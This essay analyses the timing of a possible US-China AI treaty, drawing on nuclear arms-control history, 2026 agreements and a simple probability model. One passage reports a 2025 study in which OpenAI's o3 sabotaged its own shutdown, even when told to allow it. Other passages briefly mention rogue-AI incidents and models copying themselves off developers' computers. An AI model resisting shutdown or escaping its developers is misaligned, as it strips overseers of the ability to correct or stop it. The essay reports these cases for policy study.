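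A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons is also easier to agree on, because no leader wants to lose control of his own. The bans on weapons in orbit and on the seabed likewise required governments to give up little that they wanted. Such an agreement would be useful, but it would not show that rivals could agree to stop building something they value.

### Expecting China to cheat

Dodge and Hochberg argue that American courts would make the United States obey an AI treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that China did not. They add that China would gain from slowing everyone else because it is behind in leading models and chips. They want the United States and its allies to restrict China's access to chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing, software and talent, and to develop their own AI as fast as possible.

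Dodge and Hochberg's historical examples are German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of Cold War agreements. The German case is weak evidence that verification is impossible, because by their own account other governments knew about the violations and lacked the will to respond. For the Soviet case, they would need to compare what Moscow built under the treaties with what it would have built without them, and they do not. That comparison matters because an agreement that a rival sometimes breaks may still be better than none, provided the other side finds out in time.

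The argument about Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program is more persuasive. Some of the technology the program shared and the people it trained ended up in weapons programs. This is a warning for anyone who wants to attract countries to an AI treaty by offering them a share in a public laboratory.

The United States also tried denial with the atomic bomb, using secrecy to protect its monopoly, but the Soviet Union, helped by its spies, tested its own bomb four years after the first American test. Hatz reports that Toby Ord, who studied the bomb project, concluded that even security as tight as that at Los Alamos would let key AI ideas leak and leave rivals close behind.

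Chips are harder to steal than ideas, and Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that Western control of the supply chain could last another five to ten years. But they also describe gaps in the export controls. A Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg take such evasion as proof that nobody could enforce a treaty, but it counts just as much against the export controls they prefer.

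### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Washington and Beijing took several small steps on AI in the autumn of 2026. On September 20, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out export controls on chips. Five days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced an alert channel and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

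*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The American one refers to "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the Chinese one refers to "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed on the American term. The difference matters little for an alert channel, but it would matter a great deal for a treaty to prevent superintelligence in the usual, narrower sense.

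On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This may be harder than it sounds. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding on American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. Ding finds that sharing complex technologies takes close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

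EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement he described goes further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. "Any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing a target, but "major military actions" might not. Either way, an outsider could not easily check whether a human had made the decision.

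Chip controls stalled the 2024 talks in Geneva but did not stop these agreements. The US Commerce Department tightened the controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but according to Bessent the leaders still agreed on human involvement. The nuclear test-ban talks are a less encouraging precedent. In early 1959, Washington stopped making a ban conditional on general disarmament, but the talks still stalled over inspections and the U-2 affair, and they produced only a partial ban in 1963. Separating a small agreement from a larger quarrel may make it easier to reach, but the quarrel can still return. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal could strain relations again. The existing trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027 (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*,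 2026).

### The Paris Call and the UN

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

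Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to create a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His proposal is much closer to what advocates of acting early want. It also relies on a large international forum, an approach Stimson advised against in 1945.

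The Paris Call and the US–China deal both provide for incident alerts, although no government is party to both. Alerts are attractive because they do not require anyone to stop anything. So far, these agreements do not limit the development of more capable AI, which makes them closer to the 1963 hotline than to the test ban that followed it.

### Did danger bring the agreements?

If the step-by-step reading is right, frightening events should push rivals toward agreement. The months before September 2026 offer an early test because they brought several such events. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding tool to carry out 80 to 90 percent of the work in an espionage campaign. The group attacked about 30 targets and broke into roughly four, as Dodge and Hochberg recount. The Mythos disclosure followed in April, and later incidents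 involving rogue AI led company heads and employees to call for a possible slowdown.

The timing of the September deal fits the prediction, since the deal came after weeks of calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics. Its alert channel fits too, because such a channel is a natural response to incidents, as the hotline was after the Cuban missile crisis.

But the two governments had been discussing AI since 2024, and their leaders needed something to announce. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) describes the September summit as "short on breakthroughs". The sentences announcing the channel mention no particular incident. Trump did not seem frightened either. He had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, and said in September that he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Xi was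 more cautious and said that AI must develop under human control.

The cyberattacks pushed American policy toward competition. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent called American technological leadership the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in such attacks. In June the Commerce Department had told Anthropic to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and the company withdrew two of them from public release.

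This response makes sense, because when one country's hackers use AI against another country, the victim learns to fear the attacker rather than a danger both countries share. An AI that escaped its developers and threatened both countries would test the prediction better. The evidence from 2026 therefore gives the step-by-step reading only weak support. Incidents may have helped produce an alert channel, but they have not yet led Washington and Beijing to accept limits. Records showing that either government proposed the channel because of a particular incident would make the case much stronger.

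### Learning from smaller incidents

Waiting for a shared scare is dangerous because people may not survive it, as the risks of the Cuban crisis showed. An AI disaster might also hurt only one country, or look like an attack by its rival. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the 2025 collection, notes that governments may struggle to identify who is behind sabotage or a cyberattack. An alert channel could help if it let a government admit, before the other side retaliated, that its own model had failed.

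Defenders of small steps can reply that people also learn from lesser incidents, as they did from India's nuclear test and Iraq's secret program. Hatz notes that incident reports and investigations have been crucial to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power. This is a good reply, but AI has no international body that could act on such lessons.

People can also draw opposite lessons from the same incident. In 2025 the research group Palisade tested whether AI models would let themselves be shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg treat this as a sign that AI is starting to protect itself, yet they conclude that the United States should reject arms control and move as quickly as possible. Someone who favors a treaty could cite the same experiment as a reason to stop.

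One way to reduce such disagreement is to decide what an incident means before it happens. Hatz describes a proposal by Ortega (2025) that AI developers should decide in advance which events they must report. Washington and Beijing could do the same for their alert channel. They might agree that either side must send an alert if a model copies itself outside its developer's computers, and that a second such event would start talks on limiting development. The response would then depend less on how frightened the leaders were. It would still come too late if nobody could recover from the first serious incident.

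## How the cases differ and how the advice depends on what might have been

Advocates of acting early and defenders of going step by step draw on the same few decades of nuclear diplomacy. The table compares the main cases, where "rivals" means the United States and the Soviet Union.

| Case | Did the weapon exist? | Which rivals had it? | Could they check compliance? | Had they shared a danger? | Result |
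|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bohr's appeals, 1944 | No | Neither | Only with inspectors | A war against Germany, but no nuclear danger | Nobody made Stalin an offer |
| Control plans, 1946 | Yes | The United States | Only with inspectors | No. Only Japan had suffered an atomic attack. | No treaty |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–52 | Not until November 1952 | Neither | Probably, by detecting tests from outside | No | Nobody made Moscow an offer |
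| Antarctica, 1959 | No weapons there | Neither | Yes, with inspectors | No | Treaty |
| Test ban, 1963 | Yes | Both | Yes, except for some underground tests | Yes, over Cuba and from fallout | Partial ban |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | None in orbit | Neither | Partly, by tracking satellites | Yes | Treaty |
| Non-proliferation, 1968 | Yes | Both | Partly, with inspectors in countries that gave up the bomb | Yes | Treaty that left both arsenals alone |
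| Multiple warheads, 1969–72 | Yes | The United States | Yes, until flight testing was over | Yes | No limit |
| Missile launchers and defenses, 1972 | Yes | Both | Yes, by satellite | Yes | Limits |

If treaties are easier to reach before a weapon exists, talks should have gone well when neither rival had one. The treaties on Antarctica and orbit fit this pattern, but they banned things that neither side much wanted. In 1944 and 1949 governments did want the weapon, and nobody made Moscow an offer. None of these cases includes an early offer that a rival refused or an early agreement on a weapon that governments wanted, so they don't test whether acting early would have worked for such a weapon.

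The link between shared danger and treaties has exceptions in both directions. Countries agreed to a treaty on Antarctica without a near-disaster, and the superpowers failed to limit missiles with multiple warheads despite having been through one. Every formal limit on weapons the superpowers already had came after the Cuban missile crisis, but those limits had other causes too, so the dates alone cannot show how much fear contributed.

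Two patterns have no exceptions in the table. The superpowers never reached an agreement while only one of them had the weapon, and neither ever admitted inspectors to military sites it valued on its own territory. The first pattern rests on just two failures, but a plausible explanation is that the country ahead wants to freeze its lead while the one behind wants time to catch up. Both readings are consistent with this pattern, since rivals are equal before either has a weapon and again after both do. The worst time to negotiate would be in between, as in 1946.

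### When an early attempt is worth the risk

Suppose a government can propose a treaty now and try again later if it fails, or wait and make only the later attempt. The calculation below is an original illustration with invented inputs, and it assumes the government's only goal is to maximize the chance of getting any working treaty.

Let p be the chance that an attempt now produces a working treaty, and q the chance that a later attempt does. Let s be the chance of avoiding an irreversible disaster in the meantime, and d the amount by which a failed early attempt lowers q.

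A government that waits gets a treaty with probability s·q. One that tries now gets it with probability

p + (1 − p)·s·(q − d).

Trying now is better when

p·(1 − s·q) > (1 − p)·s·d.

The left side is the benefit of trying early, which is the chance that the early attempt works when waiting would have produced nothing. The right side is the cost, which is the chance that the early attempt fails and spoils a later one that would have worked. Dividing both sides gives

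p/(1 − p) > s·d/(1 − s·q).

With s = 0.9, q = 0.6 and d = 0.1, the right side is 0.09/0.46, or about 0.2, so trying now is better if p is above about 16 percent. The table gives the threshold for some other values.

| Chance of avoiding disaster (s) | Chance that a later attempt works (q) | Harm from early failure (d) | Try now if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 16% |
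| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.98 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 58% |
| 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 30% |

Two people could agree that an early treaty has a 30 percent chance of succeeding and still give opposite advice. One may think waiting is fairly dangerous and failure does little harm, while the other thinks waiting is safe and a failed attempt would badly damage later talks.

### What each number depends on

The value of d has the largest effect in these examples. It depends on whether the failure of 1946 hurt later talks, and the evidence on that is mixed. If failure does no harm, any chance of success justifies trying. If people learn enough from a failed attempt to do better next time, d is negative and the case for trying is even stronger.

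The value of p depends on how Stalin would have responded to an early offer. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure of 1946 overdetermined, which suggests a very low p for that year. If p was 2 percent, s was 0.9 and q was 0.6, trying would have made sense only if failure lowered the later chance by no more than about one percentage point. Someone who says that a long shot is worth taking because there is nothing to lose is making a claim about d, namely that failure would not hurt the later chance.

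People usually estimate q from the agreements of 1963–1972. None of these put the superpowers' bombs under an international body, so by the standard of 1946 they failed too. A defender of the step-by-step reading who counts the test ban as a success has to estimate how likely a similarly small agreement was in the 1940s, because comparing a grand treaty now with a modest one later makes waiting look better than it is.

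The value of s depends on how lucky the world was in 1962, and it may also be tied to q. If rivals agree only after a serious scare, whatever raises q also lowers s, so nobody can assume both a safe wait and a good chance afterward. In the last two rows of the table, a 2 percent risk of disaster puts the threshold at 58 percent, while a risk of one in three, Kennedy's low figure for Cuba, lowers it to 30 percent.

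The calculation leaves out several things that could change the advice. An early treaty might be flawed. One signed in 1946 would have contained the Acheson–Lilienthal Report's mistakes about uranium and reactor fuel. Restraint also has drawbacks, especially for AI, because a halt would delay medicines and other benefits along with the danger. Someone who highly values those benefits might prefer to wait even when p is above the threshold.

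A failed approach could also make the waiting period more dangerous, as the Franck Report warned. The calculation leaves this out, because it uses the same s whether or not anyone has tried.

Governments can pursue small and large agreements at the same time. Washington and Beijing, for example, can run an alert channel while their experts draft a larger treaty. The disagreement would then be about whether proposing the larger agreement scares one side away from the smaller one, or whether the smaller one gives leaders an excuse not to pursue the larger one.

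### How AI differs from the bomb

Governments paid for and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, while companies lead the development of AI. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) cites a count of 51 notable AI models built by companies in 2023, against two built by governments. Truman could have halted bomb production with an order. To halt AI development, a president would have to bind several companies as well as persuade Beijing, and that added requirement probably lowers p.

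Private control may lower s too. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the heads of the leading AI companies with the US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. One person can likewise decide to release a model, though the harm would come later and less directly, through people who misused it. She also cites an argument that nothing in the nuclear world resembles releasing a powerful model to the public. Stimson could propose impounding the American bombs, but nobody can impound a model that people have already downloaded, and Klyman and Piliero note that users can cheaply remove its safeguards with further training.

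A country that can retaliate even after a surprise attack gains little from more warheads. This let the superpowers accept limits in 1972 without fearing that a small disadvantage would be fatal, although it did not stop them from building more. Zaidi and Dafoe see no comparable point at which the gains from AI level off. If more capable AI always brings a further advantage, rivals may never both feel safe enough to stop, and q will be lower than it was for nuclear weapons.

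That should change the advice less than one might expect. With s at 0.9 and d at 0.1, cutting q from 0.6 to 0.3 lowers the threshold only from 16 to 11 percent. The lack of a plateau also makes the leading country less willing to stop today, so p may fall by more than the threshold does.

AI's danger is also harder to see. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that the risk of AI accidents can seem subtle, dependent on theory, or fantastic, and Klyman and Piliero note that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, has not caused mass deaths. Advocates of an AI treaty have no Hiroshima to point to, which lowers p. Waiting for a visible disaster is a poor remedy, because accidents may be harder to contain with AI, which might adapt to the people trying to control it, than with bombs, which cannot.

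Verification is harder for AI in some respects. Countries could detect nuclear tests from outside and control the nuclear supply chain without disrupting much other industry. AI chips give inspectors something physical to count, and Klyman and Piliero estimate that the United States and China account for more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power. But they find no AI equivalent of the distinction between a power reactor and a plant that makes bomb material, though the consultants of 1946 did not trust even that distinction. The same AI model might help a chemist find a drug and a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

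Klyman and Piliero conclude that governments should limit how countries use AI rather than try to lock down its development. They point to the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies kept their ships but gave each other notice of dangerous maneuvers. Governments could give similar notice of large training runs. They also say the United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology for locks that keep unauthorized people from using a nuclear weapon. Little is lost if a rival declines the offer of a safety device, so d is close to zero for proposals of this sort. Such measures would help less with superintelligence, because rules on how governments use AI depend on governments being able to control it.

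Some of the differences could make agreement more likely. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe thought that today's great powers knew more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in the 1940s and had fewer directly opposed interests. AI research is also far more public than bomb research was. These differences would raise p, although the United States and China have since developed a serious dispute over AI chips.

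On balance, AI probably has a lower p, q and s than the bomb did. A lower p favors waiting, while a lower q or s favors trying now, so a list of differences cannot settle the timing. The little evidence about d comes from small talks. The 2024 Geneva talks made no real progress, but the United States and China reached narrow agreements afterward, so the failed meeting evidently did not end cooperation. Nobody knows what would follow if one government formally proposed a halt and the other refused.

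### Where AI stands on the nuclear timeline

American officials often compare AI today to nuclear weapons in the early 1940s. Gibbons notes that in 2024 a congressional commission called for a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and that in 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2". Whether the comparison fits depends on which AI capability the officials mean.

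| Capability | Position in late 2026 | Closest point in nuclear history |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting serious software flaws | Anthropic disclosed a model that could do this in April. In June, Ferguson thought China had nothing equal. | The atomic monopoly, 1945–1949 |
| Training models above the limit in the MIRI draft treaty | Companies in the United States and China had already done it by 2025. | No close match. Only one country could make bomb material on a large scale in 1946. |
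| Superintelligence | Nobody has it. | Before the first test in July 1945 |

A treaty on AI that can break into computer systems would come after the capability exists. It would face the same problem as nuclear control in 1946, when the country that was ahead asked another to accept limits. If Anthropic is right that its lead will be short, the two sides might become roughly equal much sooner than the United States and the Soviet Union did.

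A treaty on superintelligence could still come before anyone has it, so no government would have to surrender a superintelligent system. But a government would have to close down part of a large industry. Companies have already trained models above the MIRI limit, and they have data centers, investors and customers. In this respect the present resembles 1944, when nobody had a bomb but the United States was already building the plants to make one.

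The end of the early period will also be harder to recognize with AI. Bush and Conant could tell Stimson what event they were trying to date, which was the first explosion of an atomic bomb. That explosion, on July 16, 1945, was unmistakable. Experts could argue for months about whether a particular model was superintelligent, and a company might keep such a model to itself for a while.

Governments therefore cannot watch for a deadline defined as "before the capability exists." They need a measurable substitute, such as the amount of computation used in training or performance on a particular test. But better training methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability, and a test for one dangerous skill may miss another. Waiting until these measures are alarming would also leave little time to negotiate.

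### How prior beliefs affect judgments about the past

Every number in the calculation depends partly on someone's opinion about events that never happened. Philip Tetlock, who helped write the rules for judging counterfactuals, also studied how experts apply them. In research published between 1998 and 2001, he asked specialists in history and international affairs how strongly they believed certain general theories, then gave them counterfactuals that conflicted with those theories.

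One theory was that when a state threatens to become too powerful, others unite to stop it, which implies that Hitler was bound to lose. Tetlock asked whether Germany would have won the Battle of Britain if Hermann Göring had kept bombing British airfields and radar stations. In another scenario, the German army exploits local hatred of Stalin's rule and the Soviet Union collapses. The experts judged whether each change could have happened, whether it would have led to the stated result, and whether that result would have altered history much.

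Experts who believed the theory were more skeptical on all three points. Of the three, they were least likely to dispute that the change could have happened. Most often, they accepted the rest of the story but denied that it would have mattered in the long run.

People who think nuclear control was doomed all argue that Roosevelt would never have approached Stalin, that Stalin would have refused, and that any treaty would soon have collapsed. All three claims may be correct. Skepticism about a counterfactual does not prove bias, since someone may hold a theory because the alternatives seem implausible.

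Tetlock found a better sign of bias in need for closure, a personality measure of how strongly someone prefers simple and settled explanations. Tetlock and Lebow's *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001) reports that experts with a strong need for closure were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way. Tetlock's *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002) describes the same tendency in judgments about the future. Most of the experts relied on their theories to some extent, but those who preferred simple explanations did so more.

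He also asked experts to make forecasts and went back to them once the results were known. On a nine-point scale, those who had been right rated the soundness of their original analysis between 6.5 and 7.6 on average, depending on the subject, and those who had been wrong rated theirs between 6.3 and 7.1. Some who had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years defended their forecast by pointing out that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had almost succeeded. Experts who relied heavily on such defenses hardly changed their confidence in their views, while those who did not became less sure.

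Both sides of the AI dispute can defend their views against failed cases in similar ways. An advocate of acting early can say that nobody really tried in 1944, or that Baruch ruined the attempt in 1946. An advocate of going step by step can say that the talks on multiple warheads failed because the rivals were not yet equal enough. None of these excuses is unreasonable, but with enough of them, no historical case could count against either view.

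### The Cuban missile crisis as an experiment

Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow used the Cuban missile crisis to test whether experts would change their minds about how inevitable the past was. They asked experts to estimate, for each day of the crisis, the chance that it would end peacefully or violently. In one study, some of the experts first considered specific ways events could have gone differently. These experts thought a violent ending remained possible for longer than the others did.

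In another study, 34 experts divided the violent endings into smaller groups. They separated fighting that stayed in the Caribbean from fighting that spread, then endings with fewer than 100 casualties from those with more. They then divided the deadlier endings into conventional and nuclear war. Dividing the endings had the same effect, and it changed the estimates of experts with a low need for closure considerably more than those of the other experts.

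It is hard to say which estimates were better. Thinking through the ways a crisis could have ended in war may remind people of dangers they had forgotten because none of them happened. But detailed stories also feel more likely than they are, and people who imagine many of them may assign probabilities that add up to more than one. Tetlock and Lebow found that experts with a low need for closure were more prone to this error. Those who preferred simple explanations were more dismissive of alternatives but also more consistent.

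This affects the timing of a treaty through s. Two people who have read the same documents could estimate the risk of war very differently. One who remembers the Cuban crisis as a success for careful leaders might put it at one in twenty, while one who has just read about the Soviet submarine with a nuclear torpedo might put it at one in three. With q at 0.8 and d at 0.3, the first person should try for an early treaty only if its chance is above 54 percent, and the second should try if it is above 30 percent.

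### Testing historians before the archives open

Tetlock has since worked with historians on a way to check such judgments. In *Predicting the Past*, Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025) propose that historians write down what they expect documents to show, and how confident they are, before anyone reads the documents. They call these predictions "retrodictions".

Historians already make such guesses, usually without saying so. One concluded that Churchill's friendship with Roosevelt had effectively settled the dispute over Britain's First World War debts by 1940. Archives on both sides of the Atlantic later showed that the debts caused friction for decades afterward. Writing the guess down as a prediction would have made the mistake easier to notice and learn from.

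Gill and colleagues also suggest tournaments in which organizers read newly released documents and ask experts to predict their contents. The idea comes from forecasting contests of the 1980s and 1990s, which collected nearly 30,000 predictions about world events. Before an archive opens, historians who disagree could also decide together which findings would count against each of their views.

This method would suit the argument over Bohr's proposal. Historians on each side could estimate the chance that unreleased Soviet papers contain the evidence their side expects, though some of those papers may never be released.

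A historian who is good at predicting what Stalin wrote could still be wrong about how Stalin would have answered an offer. But poor predictions of the documents would be a reason to give less weight to a historian's estimate of p.
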